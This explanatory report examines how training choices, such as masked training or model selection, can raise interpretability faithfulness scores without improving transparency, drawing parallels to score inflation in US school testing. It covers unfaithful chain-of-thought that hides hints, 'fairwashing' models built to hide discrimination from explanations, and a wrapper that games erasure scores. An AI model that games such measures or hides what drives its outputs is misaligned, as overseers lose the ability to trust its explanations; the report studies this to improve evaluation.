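# How training choices can inflate interpretability scores without making models more transparent

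## What interpretability scores measure and how training can affect them

Interpretability research tries to find out why a machine-learning model produces the outputs it does. Engineers choose how a neural network learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up following, and the finished network is a very large set of numbers that nobody can understand just by reading it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Researchers have proposed many kinds of explanation to narrow that gap, and they use numerical scores to compare the explanations and sometimes whole models. Many of these scores come from perturbations, in which researchers change the model's input, its written reasoning or its internal state and record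 how the output changes.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an explanation in natural language processing (NLP). A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative receives "I like this movie. The acting is great." and returns "positive" with a confidence of 0.7. An attribution method then scores each word by how much it contributed to that output and highlights the highest-scoring words, here "like" and "acting is great".

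An explanation of a text classifier's output is plausible if it highlights the words most people would have highlighted, but the classifier may have relied on something else, such as the word "movie" or the length of the text. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its output. The paper also points out that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. If they already knew what the model was doing, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write an answer key to score explanations against. When a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, a convincing but wrong explanation may be worse than none.

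Human annotators can mark the passages they think support a verdict. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets with such markings in *ERASER*, and cautioned that agreement with the markings measures only plausibility. They said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question, and offered some simple proxies as a start. The field still has only proxies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists several definitions of faithfulness in current use that are not equivalent.

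### Three families of tests

Erasure tests work on the input. If "like" and "acting is great" really drove the verdict, deleting them should lower the model's confidence, and showing the model those words alone should leave it about as confident as before. DeYoung and colleagues made a score out of each expectation. Comprehensiveness is how far confidence falls when the highlighted words are gone. Sufficiency is how well confidence holds when only the highlighted words remain. Write $f(x)$ for the model's confidence in its predicted label on the full text $x$, $e$ for the highlighted words, and $x \setminus e$ for the text without them:

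$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x)$$

For the film review, Hsia and colleagues give these confidences:

| What the model reads | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| "I like this movie. The acting is great." | 0.7 |
| "like acting is great." | 0.8 |
| "I this movie. The" | 0.4 |

Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. The model's confidence in its verdict is slightly higher with the highlight alone than with the whole review. Since confidence runs from 0 to 1, a model that starts at 0.7 can score at most 0.7 on comprehensiveness and 0.3 on sufficiency. The two scores can never add up to more than 1, whatever the starting confidence.

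Papers define sufficiency with different signs, so their scores are easy to misread when compared. DeYoung and colleagues defined it so that a lower score is better, and some work still does, including *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025). Hsia and colleagues flipped the sign so that a higher score is better for both measures. The rest of this report follows their convention and reverses the sign of results from papers that use the older one.

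Benchmarks usually average the scores over several highlight sizes, from the top 1% of words to the top half, and compare them with the scores of a random highlight. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues got a comprehensiveness of 0.19 and a sufficiency of −0.09 from LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behavior around one input. Random highlights got 0.06 and −0.33, so the scores do distinguish LIME's highlights from random ones. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared six such metrics and found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency were among the best at telling the output of real attribution methods from random numbers. That is an easy test, though, and the metrics can contradict each other on a single sentence. For the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly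 well", sufficiency ranked LIME's explanation last of four, while a metric that counts how many words must be removed before the classifier's prediction changes ranked it first.

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, is prose, so testing it needs a different method. The most common is the hint test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a typical version. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the tester then asks it again with a line in front, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option the model did not choose. The tester counts only the cases where the model switches to B, and marks the written reasoning faithful if it mentions the professor and unfaithful if it doesn't. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a test of this kind on 12 reasoning models with six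 types of hint. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of hint-driven answers. The measured rate also depends on the grader, as three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Zaman and Srivastava object that a chain of thought that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than false. They replaced chains that had failed the hint test with three dots to see whether the answer changed, which would show that the reasoning had affected it. For one small model and one type of hint, about 60% of the failed chains passed this second test. When they drew 16 chains per question instead of one, the chance that another model mentioned the professor at least once rose to nearly 90%, although extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern. The objection is persuasive for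 the professor hint, but it is weaker as a defense of the chain a user reads, since users generally read only one. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which proposes newer metrics, presents its scores as complementary evidence rather than complete measurements of faithfulness.

Tests of internal activations examine the numbers that each layer of a network computes and passes to the next. An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from those numbers, such as whether a review mentions the acting. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), an earlier survey, found that researchers had drawn several different conclusions from this kind of success. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can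 use activation patching, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes as replacing part of the activations from one run of the model with activations from another. For example, to test whether a certain group of activations carries the verdict on a film, they copy that group from a run on a hostile review into a run on a friendly one and check whether the output turns negative. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted result.

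### Why the perturbed input is a strange one

One of the two numbers in the comprehensiveness score is the model's response to a text with words removed, such as "I this movie. The". Such a text is probably out of distribution for a classifier trained on ordinary reviews, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data, so the response may be an accident of how the model extrapolates.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a deliberately simple example. A language model is trained to label single words as positive or negative from a sentiment dictionary. A researcher then explains one of its labels by replacing the word with a special mask symbol and recording the drop in confidence. The mask symbol never appeared in this training, so the model did not learn from the data how to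 label it. The model's response to the symbol depends largely on the random numbers the network started from and on settings its designers chose for other reasons, so the explanation does too.

Hase and colleagues argue that people misinterpret the score. People expect it to reflect what the model learned from data about the evidence in the review, but it partly reflects a random seed. This diagnosis is narrower than the usual complaint, which is that one cannot tell whether confidence fell because information was missing or because the input looked odd. Hase and colleagues see no such ambiguity for a given trained model, since replacing the words is what changed the output.

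The effect can be large enough to change a diagnosis. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a brain scan on which an image classifier correctly reports a tumor. Blacking out patches unrelated to the tumor makes the classifier switch to "healthy", even though the tumor is still visible. An erasure test would therefore rate those irrelevant patches as highly important. Across many scans the errors lean toward "healthy", so averaging does not remove them.

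Interventions on activations have the same problem, which Grant and colleagues prove for a simple case. Suppose the activations that a network normally produces for one class fill a disc of radius $r$. A patched point that combines the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, outside the disc, in a state the network does not reach by itself. They also found departures from the natural range in three widely used methods. Some departures are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate pathways that are inactive in normal use, and these pathways can still produce the output the researcher hoped to see. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports disagreement about how often this happens in practice.

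### Transparency, and what a higher score might mean

A faithfulness score measures how a model responds to a set of perturbations. Transparency depends on how well a person with the explanation knows what the model relies on for ordinary inputs and can predict its behavior in cases the score did not use. For example, one test is whether a reader who has seen the highlighted review can predict how the classifier will label "The acting is great, but I left early."

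Forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg discuss, is one way to test whether an explanation helps people understand a model. People see an input and its explanation, without access to the model, and try to predict the model's decision. They must predict that decision rather than the correct answer, because an explanation can improve people's answers without helping them understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task but learn nothing about why the model decides as it does. People may also predict the model's decision correctly only because the explanation gives it away, so transparency also includes knowing what the model relies on.

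If unfamiliar perturbations make the scores unreliable, an obvious remedy is to train the model on them. Hase and colleagues proposed masked training, which hides random parts of the training texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines an attribution as faithful only if its numbers predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and if the model was trained on the perturbed states that the attribution uses or explicitly regularized for them. The paper calls the second condition validity. On this view, training on the test's perturbations makes the test a measurement rather than contaminating it, and a comprehensiveness score from an ordinary classifier is better described as undefined than as low or high.

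The argument is serious, and the mask symbol and the brain scan both support it. But validity guarantees only that the model has learned some response to a review with holes in it. It does not guarantee that the model handles that review the same way as a whole one, and people who use the classifier care only about whole reviews. Madsen and colleagues limit their guarantee to specified questions about a model and do not claim that the entire model becomes understandable. Written reasoning has a similar problem. Zaman and Srivastava warn that relying on the hint test could push developers to train models to mention hints rather than to report what shaped their answers.

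In the film review example, masked training might leave the classifier's verdict, its confidence of 0.7 and its highlighted words unchanged, but lower its confidence on "I this movie. The", the text left without those words, from 0.4 to 0.1. Comprehensiveness would then double from 0.3 to 0.6. The old 0.4 may have been noise from a model that had never seen such a text, which would make 0.6 the first trustworthy measure of how much those words mattered all along. Or the model could have learned a habit that applies only to texts with missing words, in which case a reader of the highlight would know no more than before about how it treats real reviews. Comprehensiveness is 0.6 in both cases, so the score alone can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

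## Evidence from schools that scores can rise faster than learning

Education researchers have faced a similar ambiguity for decades. When a state's math test scores rise, its students may know more math, or they may only have become better at that particular test. Researchers call it score inflation when scores rise by more than the learning they should represent. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes a 1951 warning by E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of standardized achievement tests. Lindquist expected that if a test carried rewards and penalties, teachers would come to treat the behavior it measured as their real objective and neglect the wider goal.

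Little depended on test scores when Lindquist wrote. From the 1970s on, US states increasingly pressured schools to raise them, and in the 1990s many states rewarded or punished schools according to how their scores changed. Koretz counts a test as high-stakes if educators or students feel strong pressure to raise its scores, even if no law penalizes low scores.

### Comparing two tests of the same subject

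A test contains only a small sample of the possible questions about a subject. Koretz reasons that if students have learned more mathematics, they should also do better on a different sample of mathematics questions. Researchers therefore compare the trend in scores on the high-stakes test with the trend on an audit, a second test with similar content but less pressure to prepare for it. They give both tests to the same students, or to random samples from the same population, so that differences between students can't explain a difference between the trends.

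The usual audit is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test run by the US government. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, explain why it suits this role. A national panel of experts sets its content, trained outsiders rather than classroom teachers run the sessions, and each student answers only some of the questions. NAEP reports no scores for individual students or schools, so a teacher has little to gain by preparing a class for it.

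The first empirical study of score inflation, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), used a different audit in a large, poor urban district, which it left unnamed by agreement. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, called Test C in the paper, and then switched to a similar one, Test B. Scores on both tests are grade equivalents. For third graders in spring, 3.7 is the national average, and each 0.1 is one academic month.

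In mathematics, the median school's score fell from 4.25 to 3.7 when the district introduced the new test, then climbed back to 4.3 by 1990. The researchers then gave the old Test C to 840 third graders in 36 schools picked at random from a larger sample. The median school scored 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986. Adjusting the national norms for the two tests to be equally recent lowered that score to 3.7, about six months below the district's own result on Test B. The published scores showed a recovery, but third graders in 1990 did worse on the old test than third graders had four years earlier.

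The researchers also compared the scores of individual students who took Test B and one other test. Some students took a parallel form of Test B, with new questions built to the same plan. Others took an alternate test that the researchers wrote to match Test B's content but not its format.

| Second test | Shortfall from Test B, mathematics | Shortfall from Test B, reading |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of Test B | 1 month | 1 month |
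| Test C, the district's old test | 7 months | None |
| Alternate test, same content in other formats | 7 months | 3 months |

The parallel form is the most useful control because it also carried no consequences. If students had made little effort on the researchers' tests, their scores on this form should have dropped too. Their scores hardly dropped, although practice from the first sitting may have hidden some loss of effort. The reading results are less consistent, perhaps because the district's reading scores on Test B had risen by only one month in three years, so there was little gain to inflate.

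Schools received their tests at random, but the schools under pressure were not chosen at random. The study therefore gives good evidence that scores differed between the tests, but weaker evidence about why.

### Kentucky, Texas, Chicago and New York

Later studies covered whole states and a major city. In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a test that carried rewards and sanctions for schools. Most of its questions required written answers or practical tasks. The legislature required the test to reflect NAEP's content frameworks, so NAEP is an unusually good check on the state scores. Koretz reports that after two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. That gain would move a median student to about the 77th percentile. In mathematics, Koretz and Barron found in 1998 that three-year gains in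 the fourth and eighth grades were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

Kentucky's teachers were also skeptical of the early gains. In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, teachers attributed the gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. But the flat NAEP reading result covers only the program's first two years. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the state's fourth graders made a statistically significant gain in NAEP reading between 1994 and 1998. Some real improvement may have come after the rise in scores.

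Test scores in Texas rose so much that people called it the "Texas miracle". Students had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate, and the scores also affected evaluations of teachers and principals. Klein and colleagues found that between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of color, about as much as in the rest of the country. In fourth-grade mathematics, the NAEP gains were 0.25 to 0.43, well above the national trend, but the TAAS gains were larger still, so students had learned more mathematics but not as much as their TAAS scores suggested.

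The two tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between black and white students, which shrank substantially on TAAS but grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998 the gap on TAAS was about half as wide as the gap on NAEP. Uneven inflation can reverse a comparison between groups as well as overstate the average.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of the three tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the correlation between schools' average scores on TAAS mathematics and on the other mathematics test was 0.02. The researchers hesitate to draw conclusions from this, since the 20 schools came from one part of Texas and may be unusual.

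*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) followed individual Chicago students over several years. Starting in 1996–97, the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students met national norms in reading, and it held back third, sixth and eighth graders who scored below a minimum. Scores on the city's high-stakes test rose sharply compared with the earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities, but scores on the state's low-stakes test showed no comparable jump.

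Jacob then looked at individual questions. In mathematics, students improved most on computation and number concepts, which the high-stakes test stressed, and little if at all on estimation, data interpretation and multi-step problems. In reading, they improved about equally across skills, but the largest gains came on questions near the end of the test, which suggests they kept trying longer. Jacob concludes that test-specific skills and extra effort drove most of the rise. Unlike narrow preparation, extra effort may make scores a more accurate measure of what students know.

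New York had the largest ratio of state-test gains to NAEP gains. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports that the eighth-grade mathematics gain in the first three years of the state's testing program was nearly seven times the gain on NAEP over the four years spanning that period. The state's education commissioner and the chancellor of its Board of Regents said publicly that the results were misleading. They promised less predictable tests and supported research on score inflation, including trials of audit questions placed inside the state test. The ratio depends heavily on the size of the NAEP gain, because when that gain is very small, even a moderate rise on the state test will be many times larger.

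Koretz notes that such gaps are common but do not appear in every state. Relatively few studies exist, partly because policymakers usually have no incentive to make them possible.

### How preparation can raise the score alone

Teachers can respond to a test by working harder, teaching longer or finding better methods, all of which should produce real learning. Koretz separates these responses from two others, reallocation and coaching, which can inflate scores without cheating.

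Reallocation means moving effort toward the content that the test covers. It does no harm if the abandoned material was unimportant, but it inflates scores if people still care about that material. Koretz describes both the test and the thing people want to know as weighted combinations of many elements of performance. Write $p_i$ for a student's performance on element $i$, $t_i$ for the weight of that element in the test, and $v_i$ for its weight in what people want to know:

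$$\text{score} = \sum_i t_i\,p_i \qquad\qquad \text{target} = \sum_i v_i\,p_i$$

Suppose people care equally about algebra and statistics, but the test contains only algebra. A teacher spends some of the statistics lessons on algebra, and the class goes from 50% to 70% in algebra and from 50% to 40% in statistics. The test score rises by 20 points, but the average across both topics rises by only 5. The test measured algebra correctly, so the only error is treating its score as a measure of both topics.

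Coaching prepares students for incidental features of a test, and it can distort the measurement of even a single skill. Koretz's example is the Pythagorean theorem, by which the squares of the two short sides of a right triangle add up to the square of the longest side. Students can't easily work out square roots by hand, so question writers choose triangles whose sides are whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests advised students to memorize the most common of these triples. A student who has memorized them can answer 5 when the short sides are 3 and 4 without knowing the theorem, but won't be able to find the longest side when the short sides are 2 and 3.

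Both responses depend on a test being predictable. Koretz describes research on mathematics tests in New York and Massachusetts, which found that New York's eighth-grade test covered only 58% of the state's standards over three years. Questions on the same standard were also often alike. One New York standard asked students to apply percentages to situations such as taxes, discounts and interest. Of the 12 questions on it over five years, 11 gave a starting quantity and a percentage and asked for either the product or the new total. For a standard on scientific notation, four of five questions showed four numbers written as powers of ten and asked for the largest. A teacher could tell the class to pick the number with the biggest exponent, or the biggest number in front if exponents tied, without explaining what an exponent is.

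Test makers have reasons to keep questions similar from year to year. Adapting an old question is cheaper than writing a new one, and parents and teachers protest when an important test surprises them. Similar questions also make scores easier to compare across years. But this similarity reduces random error while adding bias, so scores can be very consistent and still be too high.

Koretz adds that predictable tests lead to inflation only if educators notice the patterns and have an effective way to exploit them. Many do notice, because they see old questions and buy preparation materials. Later research found larger gains on content that had carried more weight in earlier years. There is less evidence on coaching than on reallocation. Surveys show that many teachers imitate the format of the test, but few researchers have studied the incidental details of specific tests.

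### Other explanations for the gap

Studies of courses for the SAT, a US college admission test, suggest that coaching raises scores by far less than the three quarters of a standard deviation in Kentucky. *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) cites a review of 21 comparison studies that put the effect at 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal section and 0.16 on the mathematics section, or about 9 and 16 points. It also cites a finding that more rigorous studies get smaller effects.

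In their work on New York, Koretz and colleagues accept that the SAT effects are smaller but consider them weak evidence about schools. SAT preparation differs from preparation in elementary and secondary schools, where teachers can change the instruction itself. The SAT studies also have weaker designs. Most school studies compare the same students, or random samples of the same population, on two tests, whereas SAT studies compare coached and uncoached students and use statistical adjustment or matching to remove the differences between them. The estimated effect of coaching would be too high if coached students were more ambitious in ways that nobody recorded, and it could be too low if they sought help because they expected to do badly. The SAT results are a good reason to doubt that a short course in test tricks can greatly raise a score, but they are much weaker evidence about a school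 that rearranges its lessons around a test for years.

Phelps's broader objection is that lax test security, not high stakes, inflates scores. The argument goes back to John Cannell, a West Virginia physician who reported in 1987 that every state was scoring above the national average on commercial elementary school tests. School districts ran these tests themselves, and staff could look at the questions beforehand, reuse the same form for years and do the scoring. Phelps points out that nearly all of Cannell's tests carried no formal consequences, so high stakes in the modern sense cannot explain their inflated scores.

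To compare the two explanations, Phelps estimated each state's inflation by how far its scores were above the national midpoint, corrected for its NAEP results. Inflation averaged 10.6 percentage points in states with lax test security and 8.9 in states with tight security. In a regression on 20 states, having a high-stakes test was associated with about 6.5 points less inflation, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

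Phelps calls the regression crude, and it gives the security explanation less support than the simple averages do. With the other factors held constant, tighter security was associated with slightly more inflation, though the estimate is little more than noise. Phelps says the data do not test this explanation well, because states may have described their security for a different test. The strongest predictor in the regression was a low NAEP score, but that relationship is partly arithmetic because Phelps used NAEP scores to calculate inflation.

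Phelps is right that cheating is a separate cause and that it occurs where little is at stake. IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement* describes Italian primary schools where local teachers supervise and mark the national tests. The south outperforms the north on these tests but does worse on international ones. When researchers retested Chicago classes under controlled conditions, the classes whose teachers they suspected of cheating scored much lower than before. Yet Jacob reports that the increase in cheating could explain only an extremely small part of Chicago's overall gains. Some of the disagreement is also about what "stakes" means. The administrators in Cannell's reports faced no legal penalty but plainly wanted good results to publish, and Koretz would count that pressure as stakes.

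Phelps also asks why anyone should expect two different tests to give the same result, and complains that nobody can replicate the 1991 study because it named neither its district nor its tests. The second complaint is fair, and the first has some force because even low-stakes tests can disagree. Koretz notes that US fourth graders' mathematics scores rose considerably faster on the main version of NAEP than on its long-term version, so a small gap between two trends means little. But differences in content are a poor explanation for the gap in Kentucky, where the law tied the state test to NAEP's frameworks, or for the seven-month shortfall on the 1991 study's alternate test, which was written to match the district's test and curriculum.

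Motivation is harder to rule out. Students have little reason to try hard on NAEP, but Klein and colleagues argue that this lowers scores by a similar amount every year and so does not change the trend. Their argument assumes that effort on the high-stakes test is also constant, and Jacob's results suggest that in Chicago it was not. If new penalties make students try harder on the main test only, its scores will rise faster than the audit scores even if teachers change nothing.

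Scores inflated by high-stakes programs can still contain real gains, and the audit shows roughly how much of a gain carries over to another test. *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a committee's review of studies of school incentive programs. The committee found an average effect of about 0.08 standard deviations on NAEP, which would move a student from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. Grissmer, Flanagan and colleagues (2000), in *Improving Student Achievement*, found significant NAEP gains in mathematics across most states and thought education reforms were the likely cause.

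### How far the comparison with models goes

The school evidence is most relevant to predictable tests. If an erasure test always hides words behind the same mask symbol, a classifier could learn a response to that symbol alone, just as a student whose geometry questions always use a 3-4-5 triangle can memorize those numbers without learning the Pythagorean theorem. The Texas evidence also suggests a problem with ranking models by such scores. If one developer trains on masked text and another doesn't, the ranking may reflect that choice rather than a difference in how well the explanations describe the models.

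The causes are different, though. A student has motives, and a teacher reads old tests and decides what to drill. A film-review classifier is trained by an algorithm that adjusts the network's weights to improve a number, the training objective. Koretz's condition doesn't apply here, because nobody has to notice the pattern. If the training data includes masked reviews, the algorithm will reinforce whatever response to them improves the objective. A developer might have added those reviews for an unrelated reason, so the score could rise without anyone wanting it to.

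Developers who want high scores can also inflate them by choosing among models. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a classifier, none of them on masked text, and publishes the one with the highest comprehensiveness. Some versions will score well because their highlights are more accurate, and others because they happen to react strongly to missing words. Choosing by the score favors both. Similarly, a school district can raise its scores without any coaching by keeping whichever textbook produces the best test results.

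The objection that students try less hard on a low-stakes audit test largely doesn't apply to a fixed classifier, which gives the same confidence for the same text whatever the stakes. The objection that two tests may cover different content is more serious for faithfulness than for school mathematics. Educators broadly agree on what eighth-grade mathematics includes, and every question has a correct answer. Faithfulness has no answer key or single definition, so two tests of it may disagree because they measure different things. Their disagreement is weaker evidence of inflation than a gap between a state test and NAEP.

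The school literature also contains a version of the argument that training on perturbations repairs the measurement. Koretz allows that coaching may be desirable in rare cases, such as when a format is so unusual that students do worse on it than their knowledge warrants. The unnamed district's scores fell by half a year when it introduced Test B, and the researchers attribute the fall partly to unfamiliarity and partly to harder norms. Some of the later recovery may therefore have corrected scores that were too low at first. Masked text is similarly unusual for an ordinary classifier, so the exception Koretz describes could be the normal case for erasure tests.

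The sizes of the gaps in Kentucky or New York can't settle that or show how much an interpretability score might inflate. They come from observational comparisons, in which nobody assigned some states to high-stakes testing and others to none. Researchers who study models have more control, because they can train two copies of a classifier from the same starting weights, hide words in the training texts of only one, and compare how the two copies behave on whole reviews.

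## Why a score can change while the model's decisions stay the same

Two copies of a classifier can agree on every whole review and still respond differently when words are removed. Ordinary training and accuracy tests use whole reviews, so they directly constrain the classifier's confidence on those. They constrain its confidence on the altered texts in an erasure test only loosely, if at all.

### What accuracy leaves undetermined

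Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) studied gradient explanations, which measure how much a model's output changes when its input changes very slightly. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, they assume that real data occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs; most combinations of pixel values, for instance, look like static and never occur as photographs. They prove that, under this assumption, any classifier has a counterpart that gives the same output everywhere on the surface but has almost any chosen gradient explanation. This is possible because training determines how the output changes along the surface but not in directions that leave it, and most directions leave it.

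In their simplest example, a bank scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A gradient explanation shows these weights and exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to its formula without changing any decision. The explanation now shows huge weights on income and taxes, and the weight on gender, still 0.9, looks negligible beside them.

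The theorem is about gradients, but the same trick changes an erasure score. For a woman whose income is 1 on the bank's scale, both formulas give a total of −0.8, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.69 in refusing the loan. The first formula ignores taxes, so deleting hers by setting them to zero leaves the confidence at 0.69, and a highlight on taxes has a comprehensiveness of 0. In the second formula, the same deletion raises the extra term from 0 to 400, and confidence in the refusal falls to almost nothing. The highlight then scores 0.69, the highest value possible, although the two formulas give every real applicant the same result.

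The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, and experiments show that training can produce them. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) trained 18 image classifiers to recognize an object's shape in computer-generated scenes. Some also learned to react to floor color in partly revealed images, some learned to ignore it there, and the rest trained only on clean images. The aim was for floor color to have little effect on any of them when the whole image was visible. A measure of sensitivity to floor color in the partial images clearly separated the three groups, and it closely matched how often their predictions changed in a separate test.

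Being accurate on real reviews constrains a classifier's output on some altered texts more than on others. Some real reviews are as short as "Great acting", so the classifier has seen some texts that resemble a highlight shown alone. It has seen far fewer texts with words missing, such as "I this movie. The".

### The limits of the two scores

Write $c$ for the model's confidence in its verdict on the whole review. Its confidence in the same verdict on an altered text can be anything from 0 to 1. Substituting those extremes into the definitions gives the limits that Hsia and colleagues derive:

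$$c-1 \;\le\; \text{comprehensiveness} \;\le\; c$$

$$-c \;\le\; \text{sufficiency} \;\le\; 1-c$$

When the two scores are added together, $c$ cancels:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} + \text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x \setminus e)$$

The sum therefore lies between −1 and 1. It doesn't include the model's confidence on the whole review, so the whole review affects the sum only by determining the verdict and the highlight. A benchmark that adds the two scores measures only how the model responds to altered texts.

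The highest possible comprehensiveness score rises with $c$, while the highest possible sufficiency score falls. The limits are 0.95 for comprehensiveness and 0.05 for sufficiency when $c$ is 0.95, and 0.55 and 0.45 when $c$ is 0.55. A classifier with two labels has a confidence of at least 0.5 in the one it picks, so making it less confident can change both limits without changing any of its labels. In practice, comprehensiveness has more room to rise. Hsia and colleagues' ordinary film-review classifier averaged 85.8% confidence when shown only the highlights, close to the maximum, and 77.7% when shown the reviews without them, far from the minimum.

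Suppose Model A is the film-review classifier from earlier and Model B is a copy with one extra rule that applies only to texts with gaps. For those texts, B's confidence in "positive" is 1 if any praise remains and 0 if none does. Suppose also that the highlighting method uses only the whole review, so both models get the same highlight.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the whole review | 0.7 | 0.7 |
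| Confidence in the highlight alone | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Confidence in the review without the highlight | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Model B reaches the limit on both scores, but a reader learns no more from its highlight than from Model A's about how the classifier treats whole reviews. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that makes real classifiers behave much like Model B.

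### Separating the target from the error

We can say that B's score is too high only if we know how confident a classifier should be about a text with missing words. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give one answer in *Explaining by Removing*, which is to average the classifier's confidence over all the complete reviews that fit the remaining words, such as "I love this movie. The cast is superb" and "I hate this movie. The plot is dull", giving likelier reviews more weight. They prove that no other way of extending a classifier to incomplete inputs both obeys the laws of probability and fits a given distribution of data.

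Write $\bar f$ for this average. Comprehensiveness then splits into two parts:

$$f(x) - f(x \setminus e) = \underbrace{\big[f(x) - \bar f(x \setminus e)\big]}_{\text{target}} + \underbrace{\big[\bar f(x \setminus e) - f(x \setminus e)\big]}_{\text{error}}$$

The target depends only on the model's outputs for whole reviews, so it is the same for Models A and B. If the average is 0.5, then the target is 0.2, A's error is 0.1, and B's error is 0.5. Sufficiency also splits into a target and an error, and the error is positive when the model is too confident given only the highlight.

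Training that changes only the model's response to altered texts changes only the error in the score. It repairs the score if it moves the error toward zero and inflates the score if it raises the error above zero. One training run can do both. Suppose a third classifier also gives the whole review 0.7 and has the same target of 0.2, but its confidence in the review without the highlight starts at 0.6, so its comprehensiveness is only 0.1. If training reduces that confidence to 0.5, the score rises to 0.2 and the error disappears. If training continues until the confidence is 0.1, the score rises to 0.6, of which 0.4 is inflation.

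The rise from 0.1 to 0.6 could be repair, inflation or both. The whole rise would be repair if the target score were 0.6 and inflation if it were 0.1, but the target is unknown because nobody can list every review that would fit a set of gaps. School researchers compare gains, which works if the first score was about right. A classifier's first score may be far too high or far too low, so repair can lower a score as well as raise it. In the brain scan that Sridhar and colleagues describe, for example, a better response to blacked-out patches would lower the comprehensiveness of irrelevant patches.

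This reasoning assumes that training doesn't change the model's behavior on whole reviews. If masked training also changes which words the classifier relies on in whole reviews, the correct explanation changes too, and some of the gain in the score may be real.

Covert and colleagues also prove that training with missing inputs gives exactly the right average when the model performs as well as possible on its training objective and the choice of what to hide is independent of the text and its label. Real models only approximate the first condition. The second holds for random masking but can fail if a developer trains on the deletions an attribution method chooses. Those deletions depend on the text, so the position of the gaps can reveal the label. The case for repair is therefore stronger for random masks than for masks copied from the test.

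Sridhar and colleagues report a result that can be interpreted either way. They froze an image classifier and added a linear layer to adjust its final outputs, fitted so that the prediction for an image with missing patches would match the original prediction for the whole image. On brain scans, sufficiency improved for LIME and for SHAP, another attribution method that masks inputs, while accuracy on whole scans stayed comparable. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the explanations got better.

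The explanations may have improved, because the layer corrects a real drift toward "healthy" when patches are missing, and LIME and SHAP build their rankings from the corrected outputs. But a model that keeps its prediction when patches are missing will also tend to score higher on sufficiency whichever patches the explanation picks, so the score combines any improvement in the explanations with the model's tolerance for missing patches.

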